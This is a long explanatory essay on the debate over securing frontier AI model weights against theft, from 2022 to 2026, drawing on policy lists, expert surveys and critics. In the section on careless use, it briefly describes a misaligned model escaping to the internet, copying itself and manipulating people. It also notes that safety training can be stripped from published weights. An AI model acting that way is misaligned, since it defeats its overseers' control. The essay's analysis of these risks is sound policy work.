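A well-aligned model does what its operator wants, so after a theft it does what the thief wants. Safety testing helps little and may even make things worse, because a more reliable model is also more useful to someone with bad intentions. In the example, the theft at month 6 does the least damage to the lab's lead but gives the rival the best tool. Trained refusals don't help either, because the thief can remove them. Nevo and colleagues wrote that stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

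Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he would still work on AI full-time if he knew that every system would do exactly what people wanted. One of his worries was that whoever leads in AI, or is least cautious, could gain a lot of power, and that this might be someone with very bad values, such as the wrong head of state. This concern is probably the easiest of the three to explain to a government, because it doesn't depend on believing in misaligned AI. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a later and much blunter essay, presents it mainly as a matter of national competition, in which a rival could match trillions of dollars of investment by stealing one file, and adds the prevention of AI catastrophes as a further reason.

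The harm from misuse would depend on what the model can do. Election propaganda of the kind Ladish and Heim had in mind is serious but far from an existential risk.

#### Careless use of a misaligned model

In this scenario, the thief may mean no particular harm and could end up a victim too. The model has unintended aims that tests have not yet revealed. The lab keeps the model isolated while it investigates, but the thief connects the stolen copy to the internet and puts it to work. Karnofsky thought that free access to the internet could be enough for a sufficiently powerful misaligned system to exploit security holes, make huge numbers of copies of itself and manipulate people into helping it.

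In the example, this danger is greatest if the theft happens at month 0, before anyone has looked for the faults. The danger remains if the theft happens later, because the thief can retrain the model for its own purposes and accidentally damage the lab's safety training.

Of the three, this harm depends on the most disputed assumptions. Training has to produce dangerous aims that are hard to detect, and the model has to be powerful enough to act on them, which no model in 2022 was. It is also the worst harm for anyone who accepts both assumptions, because the damage would not be limited to what the thief wanted. One LessWrong commenter thought state espionage hardly mattered because so little AI research spreads that way, but made an exception in an edit: "Obviously misaligned AIs should not be leaked."

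The claim that theft would undo safety work is partly right. A thief can remove a model's refusals, ignore the lab's precautions and use up the time the lab had set aside for testing. But any safety techniques the lab has published still work for everyone else, and Karnofsky wanted cautious developers to share such techniques widely while guarding their weights.

### How much a good outcome depends on security

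By July 2023 Karnofsky was making a stronger claim. In excerpts that 80,000 Hours later republished, he said that security kept coming up when he thought through ways the future could go well, and that there was "almost no story of the future going well" in which an evil person steals the weights and misuses them.

That observation is about the stories one person had thought of. In *Racing through a minefield*, his route to a good outcome depends on careful developers staying ahead, and any story of that kind needs someone to protect their lead. A person who expects AI to be fairly easy to control, or to spread gradually among many developers, would tell different stories.

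Karnofsky also made an argument that relies less on his own scenarios. He said that whether people worry about misalignment or new weapons, they should not want just anyone to be able to steal a powerful system and retrain it. This is a better reason to prioritize security, because it holds if any one of the harms is real. A reply in the comments on Ladish and Heim's essay makes a related point. If nobody can secure AGI development, many alignment strategies are no longer available, so it is worth finding out whether securing it is possible.

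Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a state being able to steal a model is different from its being able to do so without any risk of getting caught. If governments someday monitor AI development, they could punish theft as well as dangerous training runs. Detection would also help the lab in the example, because if it knew about the theft at month 0, it could at least choose among its bad options.

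But security uses up some of the lead that it protects. One of the LessWrong commenters argued that security takes money and usually time, and that unaligned AGI makes progress in the meantime. In the example, the lab has eight months to spare after testing if nobody steals the model. If theft-proof security delayed the lab's training by three months while the rival carried on as before, the lab would still have five months to spare, and the delay would probably be worthwhile if theft were at all likely. If the delay were more than eight months, the rival would finish its own model, without stealing anything, before the lab finished testing.

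A lab could reduce this burden by starting early. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan for the same fictional lab, Magma, lists preparing extreme security as one of three main tasks for the period before AI greatly speeds up AI research. The plan also calls for Magma to scale up its models aggressively during that period, so security and scaling still compete for staff and money.

Karnofsky himself came to think that securing weights against the strongest attackers would require very large sacrifices. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on a new version of its scaling policy, the company's published commitments on safeguards for more capable models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about the new version, he took responsibility for having emphasised the security of weights. He still called it extremely important, but said he now had a better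 sense of how difficult it was against the strongest attackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach capabilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed theft. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

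He did not think Anthropic should slow down like this on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's reason was that less responsible developers could then take the lead. The same concern made theft so alarming in 2022. Magma's lead in that scenario was under two years, so a lab in its position would lose its whole lead if it paused for several years to protect it. The argument still supports less demanding defences that delay a thief by a few months.

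## How high strategists ranked lab security, 2022 to 2023

A lab manager who accepted the case for better security would still have had to weigh it against other requests, such as safety research, outside audits and slower releases. In 2022 and 2023, several AI strategists published lists of what labs and governments should do, and two groups of researchers surveyed experts about such measures. Every list included security, but rarely at the top. In the one survey with published scores for each measure, a plan for handling security incidents ranked 8th out of 50, and security strong enough to stop a state ranked 25th.

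### Karnofsky's advice to companies, workers and governments

In February 2023 Karnofsky published several posts on his blog, Cold Takes, about how to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He gave security more prominence in some than in others, depending on the audience.

He gave security the most prominence in his advice to companies. The Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help* listed strong security with alignment research and safety standards as "some basics". He thought it could easily take years to build systems secure enough for very high-stakes AI, so he wanted companies to hire people for everyday security and people to experiment with more exotic setups that they might need once AI became more tempting to steal. He also wanted companies to discuss in advance when extremely costly security measures would be worth it, but he left open when they should adopt them.

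Karnofsky wrote that he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each of his suggestions, but he chose not to name any. This makes the advice easy to accept, since a manager could decide that their company was already doing its part. He also disclosed that his wife had equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

His other advice to companies was to avoid hype, set up governance that can put the public ahead of profit, prepare staff and investors for hard decisions, and still succeed commercially. He did not rank any of this. His piece for companies listed four key things that could help with AI risk as a whole, with security second, after alignment research. *Jobs that can help with the most important century* listed the same four with security last. The order evidently meant little to him, but he chose security both times when he could have picked many other things.

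The jobs piece lists information security second in a table of eight kinds of role, below AI safety research and engineering. Karnofsky considered all eight especially valuable and didn't say the table was ranked. 80,000 Hours did rank careers, and that April it gave information security the clearest promotion the field received in this period. But its reasons covered biology labs as well as AI companies. A career ranking also measures how much good one more person could do, which depends partly on how few people already do the work.

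Security was much less prominent in Karnofsky's (2023) advice to governments, *How major governments can help with the most important century*. He was nervous about most ways they could get involved. He thought governments find it harder than companies to drop outdated rules, and that they worry too much about beating other countries and too little about dangers to everyone. He advised them to avoid premature action, hire people who understand the risks, and find out how advanced other countries' AI was. The last of four low-risk extras he added was to encourage investment in information security. His impression was that governments are often better than companies at stopping determined, well-resourced thieves, so they could help key AI companies with security and even enforce it.

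Karnofsky's top concrete suggestion, gathering intelligence on other countries' AI, is in tension with the advice on security, because any government that followed it would have a reason to spy on foreign AI labs. He wanted the information partly so that governments would not race against a rival that wasn't close, and learning what a model can do is different from copying it. But an agency that breaks into a lab to learn what a model can do may well be able to copy it too.

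### Two of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Two months later, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, asked more of governments than his colleague had. Two of the twelve ideas are directly about security:

- The government should require "extra-stringent information security protections" for frontier models, covering computers, buildings and staff, and starting while a model is still in training.
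- It should fund research on defensive information security.

Both were meant to limit the "unintended proliferation" of dangerous models. Four more of Muehlhauser's ideas relate to the same problem. He wanted a licence for developing frontier models, partly because he thought security requirements would be hard to implement without one. He wanted a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could work together on safety and security, and clearer liability for harms, including those caused by negligent security. He also proposed controls on exporting frontier models. These would include some restrictions on API access (the interface through which outside software uses a model), because a competitor could train a smaller model on the outputs and get similar performance. Protecting the weights better doesn't prevent this technique, which is called distillation.

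Half the list therefore has something to do with keeping models from spreading. Muehlhauser wrote on Open Philanthropy's website that the ideas were in no particular order, so security's positions at fifth and eighth are not a ranking. He also said that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that the post "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone".

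Only two of the twelve ideas call for research funding, one for alignment and the other for security. He warned that funding alignment research could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can do to make it safe if the government did not specify the topics well enough. He wrote that even the broadest funding strategy for security research would help. He seems to have seen security as the safer thing to fund, though he did not say it was more important.

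Depending on the threshold, the security requirement could have covered almost no models at first. Muehlhauser defined frontier models as those with highly general capabilities above some level or, more simply, those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. His example was the amount a billion dollars could buy in 2023. GPT-4, the most capable model on the market that spring, reportedly cost less than a tenth of that to train. If Congress had adopted his example as the threshold, the requirement would have covered no model that existed then. A rule based on capabilities could have applied sooner.

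Muehlhauser also listed options that he had left out on purpose. Lizka (2023) reproduces his post in full on the Effective Altruism Forum as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*. He left out new global agreements because he had seen none that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He left out subsidies for chips and AI research because he had come to weakly expect them to do more harm than good, for example by making advanced AI arrive sooner. Because he rejected some well-known policies, inclusion on the list is some evidence of what he favoured.

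### Tyler Cowen's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the twelve ideas and answered them in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He was fine with some of them, provided regulators applied them liberally. He pointed out that new iPhone models also need regulatory consent, and that this hasn't held back progress much.

He was undecided about four ideas, which he took together: tracking chips, licensing frontier models, security requirements, and safety testing. He did not know how strict a standard Muehlhauser intended or "who exactly is to make the call". The question of strictness is a fair one, particularly for security requirements, which could mean that every lab must use strong passwords or that every lab must be able to keep out Chinese intelligence. The second rule might slow a lab down a lot. Muehlhauser had already said that none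 of his ideas was detailed enough to implement, so the two men hardly disagreed on this point.

Cowen firmly opposed two of the others. He thought that building security features into advanced chips, which could let someone monitor the chips or shut them down, amounted to a proposal for a "complete surveillance society" and would drive a lot of activity underground. He also opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harms. Ruling out such liability would remove one of Muehlhauser's ways of making labs pay for careless security. But Cowen objected to the general principle and didn't discuss labs that leave a dangerous model unprotected. A person could consistently hold a lab liable for letting a thief copy a model but not for what its customers do with it.

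He probably also opposed restricting API access, and asked whether the restriction was meant for everyone who might be a Chinese spy. He did not comment on funding security research.

Cowen complained that no one had ever modelled the fears behind these proposals. He also asked why Muehlhauser wanted so many new regulations but left existing government subsidies for AI alone, and sarcastically suggested banning Canadian researchers from entering the country. Muehlhauser's footnote partly answers the question about subsidies. He expected them to be harmful, but had not proposed abolishing any.

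One commenter on the forum thought any regulation was premature because nobody was training anything close to general intelligence. Another suggested that a handshake agreement between the few leading labs might achieve nearly as much as a law. A third wanted a version of the list written for the CIA and the National Security Agency. Zach Stein-Perlman, who was compiling his own lists of such ideas, wrote that he was tentatively excited about all twelve.

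### A line under "Miscellanea"

Later that month, Stein-Perlman (2023) compiled *Ideas for AI labs*, a reading list for AI strategy researchers. It has separate sections on coordination between labs, transparency, publication practices, outside access to models, and governance structure. "Improve your security" appears under the last heading, "Miscellanea", between items on doing more safety research and making plans.

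This may reflect how little there was to read about lab security rather than a low ranking, since the list is organised around things to read. Stein-Perlman noted that a private reading list on the subject existed but contained little about what labs should do, so the gap that Ladish and Heim's essay had left a year earlier remained.

Stein-Perlman did give a full section to the related idea that labs should delay the spread of their research on making AI more capable. Delaying publication would also keep useful knowledge from rivals, but it would not prevent theft.

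### A survey about funding

The earlier of the two surveys was *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which the think tank Rethink Priorities ran in October and November 2022 and announced in March 2023. Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky and Muehlhauser worked, commissioned it. Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it had reason to think knew about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 answered.

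The survey asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 AI governance goals. This is better than asking whether each goal is good, because money spent on one goal is not available for another. But respondents could apparently welcome funding for as many goals as they liked.

The announcement doesn't include the full list of goals or any scores, so it doesn't show how security scored. Rethink Priorities kept the results in a separate folder, which readers at first had to request access to, and asked readers to follow a policy on sharing the contents. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the policy. One goal Stein-Perlman named was to change publication norms so that AI researchers don't always publish everything right away. That goal is related to security, but it concerns openness more than theft.

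The survey also dates from just before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. One of the people behind it later wrote that the release and other events had changed the situation so much that readers might find odd omissions.

### Fifty measures for labs

The other survey has published scores. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts to rate 50 statements about practices for labs trying to build AGI. They invited 92 people from labs, universities, think tanks and nonprofits, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or said they didn't know. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on the whole survey.

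Schuett and colleagues classified six of the statements as information security. The table also includes four others about theft or break-ins. Each statement began with "AGI labs should" or a close variant. The rankings are by average score among all 50 statements.

| Place | What labs should do | People asked | Agreed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | "have a plan for how they respond to security incidents", such as cyberattacks | 39 | 97% | 1.74 |
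| 15 | "take adequate measures to tackle the risk of state-sponsored or industrial espionage" | 38 | 97% | 1.63 |
| 19 | Have bug bounty programs, which reward people for reporting "unknown vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities" | 51 | 94% | 1.50 |
| 20 | "share threat intelligence and information about security incidents with each other" | 38 | 92% | 1.49 |
| 21 | "comply with information security standards", adapted to AGI | 51 | 78% | 1.48 |
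| 23 | Have "at least two people" make critical decisions in developing and deploying models | 38 | 84% | 1.43 |
| 25 | Match security to the models' capabilities, "eventually matching or exceeding that of intelligence agencies" | 51 | 88% | 1.40 |
| 32 | "perform rigorous background checks" on directors, senior executives and key employees | 38 | 82% | 1.33 |
| 33 | "contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities", for example by cutting them off from networks | 51 | 80% | 1.33 |
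| 35 | Have a system meant to "track all copies of the weights of powerful models" | 39 | 77% | 1.31 |

The five highest-ranked measures were pre-release risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how people can use a model, and red teaming (hiring outsiders to look for a model's faults). All five mainly concern what a model does once people use it. Security ranked slightly below them.

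However, all 50 statements had a positive average score, and the average across statements was 85 per cent agreement and a score of 1.39. The statement about matching intelligence agencies, which Schuett and colleagues labelled "military-grade information security", scored 1.40, almost exactly the average. It is the only one of the ten that explicitly calls for defences good enough to stop a state, as Ladish and Heim had in 2022.

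Small differences in rank mean little. The average ratings for 20th and 35th place differ by only about 0.18, and the average for military-grade security has a standard error of 0.14, so a different set of 51 experts could easily have moved it several places. Six of the ten statements were also optional, so only 38 or 39 people rated them. A safer reading is that incident planning and protection against espionage were rated highly and the other security measures were near the middle.

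The statement about espionage scored well partly because it called only for "adequate" measures, which hardly anyone would oppose. People could agree with it whether they thought labs were already doing enough or wanted much stricter protection for model weights. The military-grade statement set a demanding standard, but the word "eventually" let people agree without saying when labs should meet it. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement throughout, and wrote that some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two and others of the period leading up to AGI.

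The 78 per cent agreement on security standards probably understates support. Seven of the 51 respondents said they didn't know, perhaps because they had not heard of the two technical standards named in the statement. Of the 44 who gave a view, 40 agreed. Tracking copies of the weights, the measure most specific to weight theft, had the lowest agreement in the table, but also mostly because people were neutral or unsure, and only one person disagreed.

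More respondents disagreed with the statement about publishing weights, which said that labs should not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that it's safe. Seven of the 51 disagreed, compared with at most three for any measure in the table. A few experts evidently wanted labs to protect their models from spies but still be fairly free to release them.

Nobody in the survey objected to labs sharing threat information with each other. Antitrust law complicates such sharing, and Muehlhauser proposed an exemption to remove that complication. Participants in a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during the survey also named antitrust as one possible obstacle to cooperation between labs.

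#### Who answered

Schuett and colleagues chose respondents for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and admitted that they had probably favoured people they knew. Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Jason Matheny of RAND are among the 33 respondents who agreed to be named. Heim was one of the seven researchers who ran the survey, and the team thanked Ladish for his suggestions. Some of the survey's support for the warnings therefore came from the people who had issued them.

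A few individuals can't account for the result, though. The answers were anonymous, but even if Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Matheny all supported military-grade security, 42 of the other 48 respondents would have too, which is again 88 per cent. The larger problem is that everyone came from the same small field. None reported working in government, where many of the people who know most about state hacking work. Bank or defence security officers might have answered quite differently, in either direction.

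Half of the respondents worked at AGI labs. Their support is more interesting because their employers would have to pay for the measures. On the whole, lab staff gave higher scores than academics or people at think tanks and nonprofits, but they gave military-grade security a lower score than the others did, 1.28 against 1.59. It ranked 34th of the 50 measures by lab staff's scores and joint 16th by everyone else's. Lab staff also gave lower scores than the others to complying with security standards, and higher scores to background checks and having two people make critical decisions.

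Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any single measure, and the gap on military-grade security is only about as large as its standard error, so the pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, people inside the labs may have preferred controls they could run themselves to demanding outside standards, or they may have had a better idea of what matching an intelligence agency would involve.

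#### What agreement costs

Respondents could strongly agree with all 50 measures without having to choose between them, whereas a lab that set out to match an intelligence agency's security would have to give up a good deal of money, staff time and speed. The survey shows that few of these experts opposed very strong security in principle. It provides no evidence of how many would have delayed a model by six months to get it, and answers to that question would have revealed much more about their priorities.

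The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two evaluators to assess the survey. According to *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, both rated it highly but raised concerns about the choice of respondents and the difference between agreeing with a practice in principle and implementing it.

Schuett and colleagues picked out three areas for labs to work on: outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, and risk management. They did not include security, although they reported broad support for it. One evaluator, in a passage that The Unjournal published, doubted that the results could support their advice on risk management, writing that one could agree that labs needed to improve but that it was "difficult to see how this conclusion can be reached" from the survey. The same applies to security. Of the 38 people who rated the statement on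 espionage, 37 agreed that labs should take adequate measures, but nobody asked them whether the labs already did.

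## Objections to making lab security a priority

People who resisted the warnings doubted that stronger defences would work, that theft mattered much, or that careful labs could bear the burden. Some also worried about how greater secrecy would change the industry. Most of the early objections are short comments under Ladish and Heim's 2022 essay. Fuller versions came later, several from people who broadly agreed with the warnings.

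### Can a company keep out a state?

The engineer who commented on the LessWrong copy of the essay thought that a lab probably couldn't stop a state's attacks without a state's help. Even the CIA and the NSA had not fully solved the problem of moles. In the engineer's view, a truly secure lab would design, make and run its own hardware, write and formally verify its own software, and give no individual full control of any machine. Every change would need approval from more people than the largest number of spies the lab might have. If two of five administrators might be spies, for example, each change would need three approvals. This would be very expensive, and every exception, such as relying on a remote factory, would create a weakness that could spread through the whole organisation.

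One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether even the largest technology companies could stop a motivated attacker linked to one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Another thought labs could become hard targets for most attackers, but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from at least copying source code. That reader expected the major powers to need some other restraint, such as treaties or mutually assured destruction.

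The same reader pointed out that espionage can also reduce risk. A developer that knows its rivals are far behind is less tempted to cut corners, and governments could use spying as an imperfect check on whether others are keeping an agreement. If so, perfect security would have a drawback that the warnings left out. The reader still expected better security to do more good than harm.

Ladish replied in the comments that an ordinary small or medium-sized company could not keep out a state. He thought a lab might do so with extraordinary effort, but said he could be wrong and called this idea an "untested hypothesis" worth testing.

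By February 2024 Ladish had moved closer to his critics. He said in his talk that labs were very unlikely to reach SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, without heavy government involvement. Governments employ the best attackers, so they are the best people to test a lab's defences, and they can try things that a hired tester legally can't, such as planting a spy. They can also put armed guards at a data centre and screen staff more thoroughly than employment law allows a company to. But he didn't want to hand over the whole job, because governments are bureaucratic, struggle to pay top engineers and know less about AI. He proposed some kind of partnership but admitted that he had no clear plan for one.

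Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" when it explained why it was replacing its scaling policy. The claim that no company can reach SL5 alone is therefore largely accepted, but its implications are disputed.

Wiblin told Karnofsky in their 2023 interview that he basically agreed with the case for security, but he questioned whether labs could do enough. In the part that 80,000 Hours republished, he said that even if a lab made the greatest computer security effort in history and raised the cost of stealing its model to a billion dollars, that would still be "peanuts to China". He suggested that perhaps labs should refuse to train such models or train them inside the NSA, and that raising the cost might only give people false comfort.

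Karnofsky didn't see how refusing to train would help unless everyone in the world agreed to it forever. He thought that if the NSA could be secure, a company probably could be too, by finding out what the NSA did differently and copying it. He also doubted that hiring security staff would give anyone false comfort, because a lab with many good security people telling it that the model was unsafe would probably feel less secure than a lab that had no idea. On the billion dollars, he said that people often botch very difficult operations, and a few failed attempts might cause enough months of delay to matter.

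His answer about the NSA seems too hasty. An intelligence agency has vetted staff and legal powers that a company lacks, and it doesn't sell access to its secrets over the internet. The point about botched operations is better, but its strength depends on what the weights are worth. As models cost more to build, spending a billion dollars to steal one becomes more worthwhile, so a lab would have to keep strengthening its defences to remain as unattractive a target.

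#### Brundage's narrower target

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* soon after the company released GPT-4.5 in 2025. He half-jokingly uses "security doomers" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with them but calls their view reasonable. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, and states can spend heavily on an attack. Stuxnet, which targeted Iran, reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

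Brundage avoids their conclusion by proposing that labs protect much less. He would have them stop trying to guard most research ideas and product plans against states, and concentrate on the weights of the few most important models. Like RAND, he chooses weights partly because few people need direct access to them, and he wants labs to limit how fast data can leave their data centres.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and the lab limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second. Copying the weights out would take about 23 days, even if the thief had sole use of the connection and nobody noticed. The same connection could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second to customers, at about four bytes per token. However, a thief could copy a hundred megabytes of source code in under two minutes. A very popular product would also need a much faster connection,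 which would let a thief copy the weights sooner.

Brundage argues that security sometimes works, noting that nobody has ever used a stolen nuclear weapon on New York. He anticipates the reply that warheads sit in storage while models are in constant use, and answers that planners also have to keep the weapons ready to fire. This only partly answers the objection, since keeping a missile ready is much easier than serving a model to millions of customers. His other example, the private keys that underpin secure websites, is closer to the case of AI models. The keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely protect them, and billions of people benefit from them without having access to them.

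But these keys, like the master keys Wiblin mentioned, are tiny. Protecting weights on the many chips that run a model would probably require confidential computing, in which the chip shields data even from the people who run the machine. Brundage himself said that the versions available in 2025 did not scale to full-size commercial models, and that nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. His argument is a good reason to develop such defences, but it doesn't show that a lab could have kept out a state in 2025.

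### Ideas that spread without spies

The LessWrong commenter who thought little AI research spreads through espionage agreed that guarding against states was extremely hard, but doubted that it was very relevant. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked Ladish which secrets were worth keeping at all. Labs described their methods in detailed papers and released code, and outsiders had already built capable open versions of GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator.

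A strong objection in 2022 was that labs already published much of what a rival needed, so a spy would gain little by stealing research that would soon appear in a paper. Ladish agreed that leading labs published a lot of their research, and thought some of them did so irresponsibly. But he thought labs were becoming less open. OpenAI had at first withheld the weights of GPT-2, an earlier model, and he expected labs to publish less as the ways people could misuse their systems became more obvious.

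If he was right, the commenter's estimate would go out of date. When labs stop publishing, anyone who wants their methods has to rediscover them, hire people who know them, or steal them, so all three become more common. Better computer security prevents only some of the theft. Brundage notes that people move between AI companies all the time and take secrets with them.

The commenter's exception for misaligned AI would in practice require most of what the people giving the warnings asked for. Misalignment may be hard to detect, so a lab would have to guard every powerful model at least until it had finished testing it.

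Ladish gave some evidence in his AXRP interview that ideas don't spread so freely. Competitors took a long time to match GPT-4, although as far as he could tell they had the computing power. He attributed the delay to the engineering work involved. But the same example makes stolen weights look less valuable in the long run. He thought that someone who stole GPT-4 could immediately compete with OpenAI's product, but would still need the source code and skilled engineers to build the next model.

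By 2025 people were citing the Chinese company DeepSeek in a newer version of the objection. DeepSeek had supposedly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, for a few million dollars, so they saw little point in guarding weights. Brundage replies that the total cost was much higher and that future models will cost far more. He also thinks people overstate what a rival can achieve through distillation. He argues that some weights will always be worth protecting well, perhaps because they cost billions or because the developer trained them on sensitive data, and that someone has to develop the protections before they are needed. This is a convincing reason to prepare, but it leaves open how much AI progress spreads through theft.

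Situational Awareness takes a harder line, claiming that "too many smart people underrate espionage". It lists what states and less capable attackers have done in ordinary times, including altering Google's source code and finding dozens of zero-days a year that took an average of seven years to detect. The list is good evidence that states could steal from a lab, which the commenter had never denied. The commenter had asked only whether such thefts explain much about who has good AI.

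That question is hard to settle because thefts may go undetected. In his talk, Ladish said he expected that states had already stolen weights and other important secrets from AI companies, and that this hadn't been catastrophic because the models were not yet capable enough. He gave no specific evidence. Because the best attackers leave few traces, a lack of known thefts would be only weak evidence against his guess. But the guess is also hard to confirm, so it isn't a strong argument for spending more on security.

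### The price of security, and who pays it

The LessWrong engineer worried that security would slow a lab down while unaligned AI advanced. This follows directly from Karnofsky's division of developers into cautious and incautious ones, because only the cautious ones would accept that delay.

Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, though he warned that the estimate was not well calibrated. At that rate, a lab would need a budget 50% larger than that of a rival that spent nothing on security to match the rival's other spending. Ladish also cited RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research might take five years. On AXRP he added that money alone would not be enough, because a lab would also need people with the right expertise and would have to know how to recognise them.

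He called the result a "tragedy of the commons". He thought a lab's own incentives might get it to SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and perhaps get a few companies to SL4, but not to SL5. Even if some companies did everything they could, others probably wouldn't, and the careful ones would be at a disadvantage.

In the AXRP interview, Ladish and his host, Daniel Filan, gave examples of how little of the loss from a security failure a lab would bear. OpenAI once let users see the titles of other people's chats, which was embarrassing but, Ladish thought, did not hurt the company financially. He thought even the theft of GPT-4's weights would harm OpenAI without destroying it, because it would go on to train the next model. Filan suggested that OpenAI might not lose any revenue if North Korea stole the weights, since nobody there was going to pay for GPT-4 anyway. Ladish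 compared labs to start-ups, which rationally neglect security because they are more likely to fail for lack of customers than because of hackers.

Tighter security could also make it harder to recruit researchers. A physically isolated site would help against spies, but Ladish doubted that researchers who could earn millions of dollars a year elsewhere would move to the desert to work at one.

Brundage thought lost speed was a bigger drawback of security than the expense of equipment. Restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and dividing up knowledge within a lab means fewer people look at each problem. He thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest over language models, so a measure that halved a company's pace or drove its researchers to a nearby rival would be "simply untenable". Some traditional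 security methods would defeat their own purpose. Requiring a security clearance for everyone could destroy the lead that the clearances were supposed to protect, because American labs depend on so many foreign citizens.

His solution is to make security cheaper for everybody. Governments already fund research whose benefits no single company can capture, and countries with well-guarded nuclear weapons help others to guard theirs. New tools can sometimes improve security and convenience together, as a single login for many services did. Brundage names two priorities:

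- Confidential computing needs public and philanthropic research money, and perhaps tax credits for chip companies that bring it to market sooner.
- Labs need free, well-documented software that lets employees use and retrain a model without being able to copy it.

Sharing the cost of the research would weaken the objection considerably, because a careful lab would no longer pay for it alone, though it would still bear the inconvenience. Brundage admits that some of the burden probably can't be removed, and that nobody knows how large that part is. His essay also comes from the same circle of people as the warnings, since he thanks Heim, RAND's Sella Nevo and Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, for their comments.

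Karnofsky disputes the idea that labs are stuck in a race they would all like to leave. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down, and that these developers would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down and would find recruiting easier. On this view, a voluntary agreement on expensive security would fail because several parties wouldn't want it. Governments could still impose a rule on all of them, as Ladish wanted. Brundage's approach needs less agreement, since even a developer who doesn't care about catastrophes might use cheap, easy protection.

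#### What else the money could buy

Money spent on protecting weights also can't be spent on other kinds of security. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old policy had led it to concentrate on a few measures, above all limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He thought these limits were a pretty good bet, but worried that the company had neglected many small, dull improvements that would help against all sorts of attackers. By 2025 he was also stressing sabotage and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can plant in a model during training without stealing anything.

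Demanding requirements may also distort a lab's judgement, because a lab that can't meet them has a motive to underestimate its models' capabilities. Under its old policy, Anthropic could have had to pause if it declared a model capable enough to need protection from states. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not that capable, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. GovAI lists this perverse incentive among the reasons for changing the policy, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants strict security rules.

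Some readers suspected the argument was too convenient. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one argued that frontier developers help create the political climate they complain about and should be telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Another was astonished that so few people had mentioned the money Karnofsky's household stood to make from Anthropic. His estimate of the costs could still be right, but his financial stake is a good reason to want the same estimate from someone without one.

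### Openness and the concentration of power

People who want developers to publish their models' weights see restricting access to the best models as part of the problem. Wiblin once suggested that security could unite groups that disagree about nearly everything else in AI. In another interview that 80,000 Hours excerpted, he told Tantum Collins, who had worked on AI policy at DeepMind and the White House, that most people would consider strict security for frontier models good or at worst neutral. Collins agreed, but they were overlooking the people who want weights published.

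In October 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They accepted that people could abuse openly available models but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They thought it naive, or even dangerous, to treat tight corporate control as the only protection against large-scale harm.

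Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied this argument to theft in a public letter in July 2024. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, and that most technology companies are far from able to stop them stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive. Keeping models closed, he argued, would therefore leave the best AI with a few big companies and hostile governments, while universities and small businesses went without. He shared the LessWrong engineer's pessimism about security, but used it to argue for giving the weights to everyone.

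Zuckerberg's argument only works if theft is quick and certain. If a lab can hold off a state for a year, or limit it to stealing an older model, keeping the weights closed does hold the state back. Meta also had less to lose than most labs from releasing its models, because selling access to them was not its main business. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, since superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Others continued to press for openness. That August the researcher Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project, a campaign for more American open models, mainly because Chinese developers had pulled ahead in publishing them.

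The case for outside scrutiny of models is stronger than the people issuing warnings tended to admit, and Ladish's own work supports it. His research group cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, and showed that anyone with a model's weights can do the same. Fewer people could have discovered this about a closed model, because customers who reach a model only through the developer's servers can't freely inspect or alter its weights.

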